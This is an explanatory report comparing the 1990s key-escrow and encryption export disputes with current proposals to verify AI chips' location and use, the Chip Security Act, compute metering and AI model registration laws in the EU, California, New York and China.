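# Encryption policy battles and mandated AI verification

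## Key escrow and the encryption disputes that followed

Encryption policy determines who may make, sell and use encryption tools, and whether the state can read the data they protect. Since 1993 governments have tried several times to secure exceptional access, a built-in way for the state to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. The best-known attempt was key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of each user's decryption key so that the state can obtain it with legal authority. The US government proposed it in 1993, recast it in 1996 as "key recovery" and abandoned it around 1997.

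Governments now require, or are considering requiring, that AI chips prove their location, that developers register their models with an authority, and that AI-generated text, images and sound carry marks that others can use to trace them. These are verification mandates, which are legal duties to build or run a system that lets others check a fact about AI chips, models or outputs. The chip proposals rely on attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity, location, software or activity. Some critics expect these mandates to fail as key escrow did. Defenders answer that checking a fact about a machine is different from reading a person's messages.

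### Keys and export law

*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the 1990s disputes, defines encryption roughly as combining a message with a secret value, the key, to produce gibberish that only someone with the right key can turn back into the message. The ciphers that protect phone calls and stored files use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Devices usually make a new key, called the session key, for each call or connection, so an eavesdropper who gets one session key can read only that conversation.

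The length of a key, in bits, determines how many values an attacker must try if the cipher has no other weakness. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values as a 40-bit key, and an 80-bit key has almost 17 million times as many as a 56-bit key. Much of the argument in the 1990s was about what key lengths companies could use in the products they exported.

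Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had little competition in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate in secret. Each has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private key that decrypts it. A year later the US government issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher for civilian use. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study ordered by Congress. Public-key methods also made digital signatures possible. The owner of a private key signs a statement, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it. Attestation depends on signatures of this kind,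 which do not conceal the statement being signed.

American law let people encrypt as they liked at home but restricted exports of encryption. Encryption had been a tool of armies, diplomats and spies, and the government kept most of it on the US Munitions List, which covers goods that are "inherently military in character". Companies therefore needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. The National Research Council found that the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, because American intelligence agencies listen to foreign communications. The other was to watch and influence what companies built, since any firm that wanted a licence had to show officials its product in detail.

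The list a product was on determined how the government reviewed its export. The State Department, which handled munitions, could take as long as it wanted, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department, which handled "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military applications, had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere, and courts could review its decision. Until 1983 the Munitions List covered all cryptography products, and the rules began to distinguish verifying information from hiding it only as the government relaxed them. Products that only checked identity or detected tampering, without hiding any content, moved to the Commerce Department's list case by case from 1987 and as a class in 1990. From 1992 mass-market software could also move there if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

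Those rules also affected the domestic market. Manufacturers disliked making one version for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, which draws on interviews with people on both sides of the dispute, notes that many manufacturers made only the weaker version.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between the base and handset of an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would buy it. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who worked at AT&T at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative and the government persuaded AT&T to use that instead, promising to buy a significant number of the devices at over $1,000 each. The administration believed it had three choices: do nothing and lose wiretaps, promote weak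 encryption and leave everybody exposed, or promote strong encryption with a spare key. It chose the third and announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993.

Clipper was an encryption chip for telephones, built to resist being opened and studied. It ran Skipjack, a cipher with 80-bit keys whose design the NSA classified. Outside experts with security clearances had little time to review Skipjack, but reported finding no shortcut for breaking it. The secrecy also protected the escrow scheme, since a manufacturer who knew Skipjack's design could have built telephones that used the cipher without giving the government access.

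That access relied on two further keys inside each chip. The unit key was different in every chip and fixed for the chip's life, while the family key was in practice the same in all of them. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a session key, and each chip then sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), all encrypted with the family key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had received a field that passed its check.

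Two escrow agencies each held one component of every unit key. Joining them took a single operation, the exclusive-or:

unit key = component A ⊕ component B

Each bit of the result is 1 where the two components differ and 0 where they agree, so either component alone is useless. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) set out what police would have to do to read a call:

1. Get legal authority for the wiretap, normally a court order, and record the encrypted call.
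2. Use the family key to open the access field and read the chip's serial number.
3. Take the serial number and proof of the authority to both escrow agencies, and collect the two components.
4. Combine the components into the unit key, unlock the session key with it, and decrypt the call.

One unit key was enough to hear both speakers. It would also decrypt every other call to or from that telephone, even outside the period a judge had approved. Splitting the key between two agencies protected it until its release, but after that only procedure kept the police from listening to the suspect's other calls. The two agencies were also not very independent of each other, since both belonged to the executive branch. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named them as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a division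 of the Treasury.

The scheme was officially voluntary. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) made Clipper an approved option for unclassified government communications, despite opposition from almost everyone who sent in written comments, and even federal agencies could ignore it. The government applied pressure through purchasing and export law. It bought Clipper telephones itself and opened a route for exporting them to most countries, while it continued to restrict exports of the strongest products without escrow. The White House also said in 1994 that it did not intend to restrict encryption at home, but there was some reason to doubt this. A classified 1992 FBI report, which Jarvis and Martin quote, had argued for prohibiting cryptography that police could not decrypt in real time, and when the White House addressed the question of legal restrictions in 1993, it left the matter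 to a later review.

### Key recovery, and the end of the policy

Clipper did not last long. Within months of the standard's publication, Blaze showed that a user could forge the access field, and AT&T remained the only company to build a full product around the scheme. The idea of a spare key lasted longer than the chip, and in September 1995 officials were already discussing escrow software that companies could export with keys of up to 64 bits.

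On 12 July 1996 the White House's *Administration Statement on Commercial Encryption Policy* (1996) revised the policy and renamed it key recovery. "Trusted private sector parties" would now hold the spare keys, and some organisations could keep their own. Users could choose any cipher, so the secret algorithm and the sealed chip were no longer necessary. The plan covered stored files as well as communications, and officials now presented it as a convenience, since a business could recover its data if it lost a key or an employee left with one. Police with proper authority could get the key from the same place. The administration admitted that some people would not join a voluntary system and would rather risk losing their data.

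The government could offer companies export permission. Under the White House's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996), issued on 1 October, a company could export 56-bit products after a single review if it committed to building products with key recovery. Licences ran for six months, and the government would renew them only if the company met agreed milestones. After two years, exporting 56-bit products without key recovery would again be illegal, while products with key recovery would face no limit on key length. On 15 November President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list, but kept products designed for military use on the Munitions List (White House memorandum, 1996). The Commerce Department put the transfer into effect on 30 December.

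At first the bargain appeared to work. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed a Key Recovery Alliance in October 1996, and it grew to more than fifty members. It is doubtful how many of them meant to keep their side of the bargain. Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA was a founding member, wrote in *The New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to people's lives.

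No single announcement ended the policy. On 4 September 1997, Justice Department official Robert S. Litt was still recommending key recovery to a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Robert S. Litt Deputy Assistant Attorney General Concerning Encryption*, 1997). Jarvis and Martin say the policy was abandoned late that year, after the European Commission opposed such schemes, and they mainly credit American companies that feared losing foreign sales. Kehl and colleagues date the end of the Clipper chip to Blaze's discovery in May 1994. The two dates are compatible because the policy continued for three more years without the chip.

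The export rules lasted longer, while three lawsuits challenged them on free-speech grounds. In December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, lifted controls on mass-market encryption products with keys of up to 64 bits. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced a much broader relaxation, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) carried it out on 14 January 2000. American companies could now sell encryption of any key length to private buyers anywhere except seven countries that the US listed as supporters of terrorism. They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments.

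The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) lists duties that remained, including a one-time technical review for most products and reports after certain sales. A company could begin exporting to private buyers 30 days after it filed a complete request, unless officials told it otherwise. Source code that anyone could obtain free of charge needed no review, and the programmer only had to send the government a copy or its internet address by the time of release. U.S. encryption regulation thus ended the decade closer to registration than to licensing. This makes it too simple to say that the government lost, and it makes these rules a closer precedent for model registration than Clipper.

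### Later rounds

Most of the other disputes over access did not involve escrowed keys.

- In October 1994, while Clipper was still official policy, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which obliges telephone carriers to build their networks so that police can carry out authorised wiretaps.
- In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, from documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had engineered a weakness into a random-number generator in an international encryption standard.
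- In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone that had belonged to Syed Farook, one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting, and dropped the case after it reportedly got in with a third party's help.
- In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services, encrypted ones included, to scan for child sexual abuse material.
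- In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from the UK.

### Four measures for a comparison

Three of the four measures that follow come from questions that Blaze recalls cryptographers asking almost as soon as they heard of Clipper. They asked how the government would protect the database of keys, why industry would pay for special hardware when software could do the job, and why criminals would use a system that the government had announced it could decrypt.

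**Security flaws** are weaknesses that a required mechanism adds to a system, as opposed to ordinary bugs in a telephone or an AI chip that would exist without the mandate. A store of escrowed keys is one example, because a thief who copied it could decrypt previously secure calls. The equivalents to look for in the AI proposals are signing keys inside chips, functions that let an outsider restrict a chip, and registries that hold sensitive details about models.

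**Adoption** is how widely manufacturers and users take up a mechanism, and whether they do so by choice, for a reward or because the law requires it. A count of adoption must include only products that contain the mechanism. AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephones by early 1996, but the National Research Council points out that these included models without Clipper, so the number of escrowed telephones was lower.

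**Circumvention** is the avoidance or defeat of a mechanism by the people it is meant to catch. They can tamper with it or use an alternative that lacks it, as people could by choosing free encryption software over a Clipper telephone. This can happen even if the mechanism has millions of honest users. How much it matters depends on the mechanism's purpose. A system for tracing most AI-generated images can still work if some people evade it, but a system for finding a few smuggled chips may not.

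**Surveillance creep** is the extension of a monitoring system to purposes, people or data beyond those for which it was introduced. Judging whether it has happened requires a written record of the original purpose and a later use to compare with it. In 1996 the cryptographer Philip Zimmermann gave the US Senate the classic warning that a future government could use a surveillance infrastructure against everyone who opposed it. Clipper had too few users to test that warning, so the evidence on creep has to come from systems that governments did get built, especially those required by wiretap mandates.

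## How AI chips could be made to prove where they are and what they do

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), installed by the thousand in data centres. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but officials struggle to track a chip after it is sold. It may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its final user, and any of them could divert it. Most proposals for building a check into the chip begin with attestation.

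### Attestation

The H100, a data-centre GPU made by the American company Nvidia, already has the necessary parts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists them as keys fused onto the chip during manufacture, a start-up process that checks the signature on the chip's firmware (its low-level control software), and a function that produces signed reports for another machine to verify. A check takes four steps:

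1. In the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key into the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. Later, a verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that the verifier has not used before.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key, along with any facts the verifier wants, such as a fingerprint of its firmware, and sends back the result.
4. The verifier finds the chip's public key in the manufacturer's records and checks the signature.

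The random number makes each reply usable only once. Without it, a smuggler could record a valid reply before moving the chip and send the recording to the verifier for years afterwards.

A valid signature shows that a device with the right key answered the challenge, but not that the rest of the reply is true. A chip running altered firmware could be anywhere in the world and still sign a statement that it was in Singapore. The firmware check at start-up makes this harder, but a verifier still needs other evidence of the chip's location.

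Each Clipper chip also had its own secret key, but the escrow scheme required two agencies to hold its components. Attestation requires outsiders to hold only the public key. If the manufacturer kept no copies of the private keys, someone who stole its records could check signatures but not forge them.

Nvidia designed these functions for cloud computing, where several customers share machines and want assurance that nobody else can interfere with their work. Export enforcement is harder because the suspect may own the chip and have physical access to it. Ansari quotes a RAND report's warning that the H100's protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that an adversary with physical access might extract the key.

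### Locating a chip by timing its replies

GPS works badly inside data centres, since the buildings block satellite signals, and people can fake those signals fairly easily. The main alternative is ping-based location verification, which bounds a chip's distance from a trusted server, called a landmark, by timing a signed reply. The landmark sends a challenge, starts a clock, and stops it when the reply arrives. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms), so:

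maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal had at most 5 ms to travel in each direction, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the landmark. A circle of that radius around Singapore contains Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta but no part of mainland China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 ms to reply to a landmark in Singapore. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

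An operator can delay a reply but cannot remove the time the signal needs to travel, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. Sending the reply through a relay in the approved country, such as a virtual private network, only lengthens the journey. The check can fail, however, if the key is somewhere other than the chip. If a smuggler moved or copied the key to a computer in Singapore, that computer could answer quickly while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

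A quick reply proves that the key is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because the chip may have moved, the network may have been busy, or the cable may have taken a long route. So the result is safer to use as an outer limit than as a position on a map. Someone can shift an estimated position by adding different delays to the replies going to different landmarks, but cannot make the chip appear to be inside a circle that it is really outside.

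The size of the circle depends on how long the chip takes to sign the challenge and how fast the signal travels. A verifier who knows that signing takes 1 ms can subtract it and reduce the 1,000 km limit to 900 km. But if the smuggler finds a way to sign faster, the verifier has subtracted too much and the true limit is larger. Radio and laser links through the air carry signals at nearly 300 km per ms. A verifier who wanted a limit that no equipment could beat would use that speed, and 10 ms would then mean 1,500 km.

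This precision is enough to tell Singapore from China, but the method is much weaker near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from Chinese territory, and a signal in fibre can make that round trip in under 2 ms. Ordinary network delays can easily exceed that. To be sure a chip had stayed in Hanoi, a regulator would need a landmark very close to it and an unusually direct connection.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that companies could add such checks fairly cheaply through software alone. Ansari reports that the paper estimated the cost of setup and maintenance over several years at less than $1 million, using several dozen landmarks. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s. A demonstration with a cooperative operator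 shows that the timing works, but not how the method would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

### The CSET comparison

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared ping-based verification with the alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three, explained the comparison the following month in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers considered five families of methods:

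- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, timing, and working out a chip's position from the networks it connects to

A method for verifying a chip's location had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. Video's shortcoming is fairly intuitive, since an operator could film the right chips in the wrong building.

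To choose between the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Ping-based verification detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

That is a strong result about relative cost, but the number of scenarios makes it sound more certain than it is. The ranking holds across all 10 million simulated combinations of assumptions, but those combinations could all be wrong, and some of the important quantities are unknown. Feldgoise says nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, because investigators only see the cases they detect. He also calls the amount of smuggling that the added costs would deter "unknowable". And since the simulation compared the two methods only with each other, a government can't use the ranking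 to judge whether either is a better use of money than hiring more investigators.

Overall, the researchers are more cautious than the simulation might suggest. They expect location verification to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but think its shortcomings have received too little attention. That cost sounds higher than the IAPS estimate, perhaps partly because CSET's preferred system includes physical inspections to follow up the leads, while the IAPS figure covers setting up and maintaining the timing system.

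They would also make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, because a chip may change hands several times and a duty that falls on each new owner is easy to lose track of. That body could be the chip designers, trusted third parties, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that succeeded the Bureau of Export Administration. They recommend that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

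### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already runs its own tracking system, Fleet Intelligence. The free software shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors their condition, and uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, dates the software's announcement to December 2025. Nvidia told Reuters at the time that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

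By the following autumn Nvidia was presenting Fleet Intelligence as an anti-smuggling tool. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs, to use the tool. Nvidia said that more than 100,000 GPUs were already using it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). For comparison, Tavenner cites one estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

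EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the location check as combining communication delays with telemetry, the operating data that servers report automatically. The records then go to BIS for its audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there.

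Fleet Intelligence is a supplier's requirement rather than a legal one, so it is not a verification mandate, but it weakens the argument that tracking is technically impossible. A cloud company that wanted to hide its chips would have little reason to run the software on them, so someone would need a list of the chips that should be reporting and would have to investigate any that failed to report. The company that monitors the chips also profits from selling them.

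### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a companion bill in the House six days later. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes its central requirement as "a location verification mechanism on export-controlled advanced chips". In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version that loosened that requirement considerably.

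Under the committee's version, an exported chip needs a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic on-site audits would be enough and that ping-based verification is just one of about four options. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also mentions company statements as an option. The Act could therefore take effect without adding anything to a chip. Rehman, who does not claim legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a company could move its chips before the inspectors arrived.

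Commentators disagree about who would choose the mechanism. The Heritage Foundation, which supports the bill, says companies would decide and the Commerce Department could add secondary requirements. Rehman says the Commerce Department would decide. Under the committee's wording, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Secretary could do that by naming one method or by accepting several, which the CSET researchers recommend for an initial testing period.

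The committee also gave everyone more time. The table follows Rehman's comparison of the two versions.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year of enactment |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger, "enhanced" mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
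| Requirement to use enhanced mechanisms | The Secretary "shall" impose it if appropriate | The Secretary "may" impose it within two years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, the first duty could start as late as December 2027 and the enhanced mechanisms as late as December 2030. The Commerce Department could move faster.

The reporting rule may matter more than the deadlines. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the 2025 bill as requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The committee's version would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted and a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism has passed. A slow network connection could cause such a failure in ping-based verification. The revised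 rule would catch more smugglers than one that required evidence, but would also produce more reports about honest owners. A separate clause allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

Neither the verification duty nor the reporting duty involves a kill switch, which would let an outsider turn a chip off. A chip that failed a check would keep working while its owner or BIS investigated. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that neither timing checks nor the bill requires a backdoor or a kill switch, although Nvidia fears that any form of tracking would make it lose the trust of foreign customers. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, says a ping would confirm a chip's approximate region without revealing the model it was training or the data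 it was processing.

A chip industry group and one of the bill's sponsors also disagree about whether companies could comply. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, says Nvidia staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reports that the staff put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's recollection. Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable.

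Supporters have tried to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always enacts. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures aimed at China. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, negotiators were still considering the Chip Security Act for the final text. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Act was then still a proposal, and its wording could change again.

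### Licensing, metering and proof of training

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or its firmware that report on or restrict how the chip is used. The simplest fact a regulator might want from a chip is its location. Some proposals would also have chips report how much computation they have done or prove how a model was trained, and others would stop chips from working without permission.

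Ansari's paper, published in April 2026, sorts 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Several of them, such as export controls and physical inspections, require no change to the chip. Ansari rates each on a four-point scale:

- **Currently deployable:** working systems or functional prototypes exist.
- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
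- **Requires R&D:** the mechanism is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- **Speculative:** only a concept exists.

Software-based location checks and attestation using existing commercial hardware are feasible in the near term. Remote licensing, compute metering and proof of training all require R&D, at least in forms that could withstand a determined adversary. Of these three, remote licensing is probably the closest to use and proof of training the furthest away, based on how much of the technology already exists.

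**Remote licensing** would make a chip depend on a signed licence that expires. The chip would generate a random number, an authority would sign a licence containing it, and the chip would check the signature and work until the licence ran out. In one RAND scheme, a GPU without a current licence would drop to 1% of its performance, while other designs would stop it completely. An authority could also combine licensing with a location check and refuse to renew the licence of a chip that had moved. This would create a kill switch, which the Chip Security Act's verification duty does not involve.

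Parts of such a system are already on sale. Chips can verify signatures, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But Ansari also cites Sastry and colleagues, who call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". The political obstacle may be larger than the technical one, since few governments would want to depend on chips that another country could switch off. Some researchers have therefore suggested requiring several governments to approve a large training run before it could start, an idea Ansari considers speculative.

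**Compute metering** would count the arithmetic operations a chip performs. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but regulators rely on developers to report the figure. The H100 has counters that could supply it. However, Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary because the chip's firmware can access them.

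One alternative would spread thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the design would add 400 million transistors to the H100's 80 billion, an increase of 0.5%. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would leave enough room for protection against physical attacks. Another design, flexible hardware guarantees, would put a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip.

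A regulator could learn little from a single chip's operation count. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, so reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations would take one chip about 116,000 days at full speed, or 10,000 chips about 12 days. To apply the threshold, a regulator would have to add up the counts from all the chips involved and know that they had worked on the same model.

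**Proof of training** would also show how a developer had produced a particular model. During training, the developer would regularly save the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and record which data it was using. A verifier could then rerun a few segments of training to check whether each led from one saved version to the next. In Shavit's proposed version for regulators, the chip's firmware would save the weights and compute a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. Inspectors would later compare the hashes from a sample of chips with the developer's account. Nobody has yet produced a version that is both secure and efficient enough for large training runs.

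Attestation might eventually prove other things about a chip's work, for example that a developer ran a particular safety test. Ansari writes that current GPUs can do this only for work on a single chip, while the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips.

Governments already have a less exact way to find out what chips are doing. Cloud companies record which chips each customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network capacity. Software that analyses such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work, and the method cannot cover companies that own their chips.

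These functions would send different information out of the data centre. For functions that nobody has built, the table lists the proposed recipients.

| Function | Readiness | What leaves the data centre | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of identity and firmware | Near-term with existing hardware | The chip's identity, a fingerprint of its firmware and a signature | Whoever sends the challenge, such as a cloud customer |
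| Ping-based location verification | Near-term | A signed reply and the time it took | The operator of the landmarks, which would tell BIS about chips out of place |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use | Location, identity and data on the machines' condition | The customer, through Nvidia's service, and BIS auditors for location records |
| Analysis of cloud records | Deployable with cooperative customers | Customer identity, chip-hours, power and network use | The cloud company, and a regulator if the law requires reports |
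| Remote licensing | Requires R&D | The chip's identity and a random number | The licensing authority |
| Compute metering | Requires R&D | A count of operations | A regulator or treaty inspectorate |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Hashes of the weights, then the weights and data for the segments checked | The verifier, through a computer cluster that both sides trust |

Remote licensing would reveal almost nothing about a company's work, but would give an outsider the power to stop that work. With proof of training, the hashes are harmless to disclose, but checking them means repeating part of the training with the real weights and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit therefore proposes running the check on a neutral cluster, so that the verifier learns whether the records match without taking the model.

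Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the companies had started in December 2026, enough chips would be in use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

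## How model registration and output tracing work

Until chips can count their own operations, regulators learn about an AI model mainly from the company that trained it. Model registration legally requires the developer to notify an authority or file information about the model. The term covers three quite different arrangements.

- **Notice:** the developer tells the authority that it has a model, or simply who it is and whom to contact.
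- **Filing with safety documents:** the developer also supplies or publishes risk assessments, test results and incident reports.
- **Approval before release:** the developer must wait until the authority agrees. This is licensing, even where the law calls it filing.

American encryption exports moved from approval towards notice between 1996 and 2000. AI law has mostly started near notice, except in China.

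### Notice and safety filings

The California and New York entries below follow the statutes. The California text comes from AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the New York text comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Law | Who is covered | What the authority receives | What the public sees | Penalties |
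|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Notice, serious-incident reports, and technical documents on request | A list of the models and a summary of each one's training data | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
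| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | The same, plus a statement about the company | The same, plus a list of large developers that have filed | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| China's filing system | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | A security assessment and filing documents | The service's name and filing number | Fines, suspension or blacklisting |

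In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and it can release the model without waiting for an answer. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand safety documents, fine the company and, as its strongest power, restrict a model already on the market.

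Under California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, developers mostly publish their documents themselves, and the law creates no register of models. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. A developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new model, giving basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers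 have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

New York copied most of this but cut the 15 days to 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). One clause of the Act looks like licensing, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but nothing about the model. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the statement, and the Act gives it no power to reject a complete one because a model seems dangerous.

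The New York statement is essentially a notice, but the office decides what else the statement must contain and can add reporting requirements by regulation, without a new law. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty. Over a year, that is $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-risk summaries from public records requests. Developers can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must keep the full versions for five years. California may still send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and New York may send both incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide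 Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing these documents among the states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

All three Western laws rely on developers' own counts of training operations. But SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it gives its yearly advice on the definitions, to consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. Compute metering might eventually make such verification possible.

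### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring approval. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that companies must get any AI service through a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before opening it to the public. The regulator describes a narrower requirement, which according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) applies to services with "attributes of public opinion influence or the capacity for social mobilization". Under either description, the filing is a licence, because a service that must file cannot launch if it fails its assessment.

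Each system's trigger also reflects its purpose. California and New York chose a computing threshold because they worry about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In China, a provider may have to file for a chatbot however little computing went into it, because the regulator is concerned with the chatbot's effect on the public.

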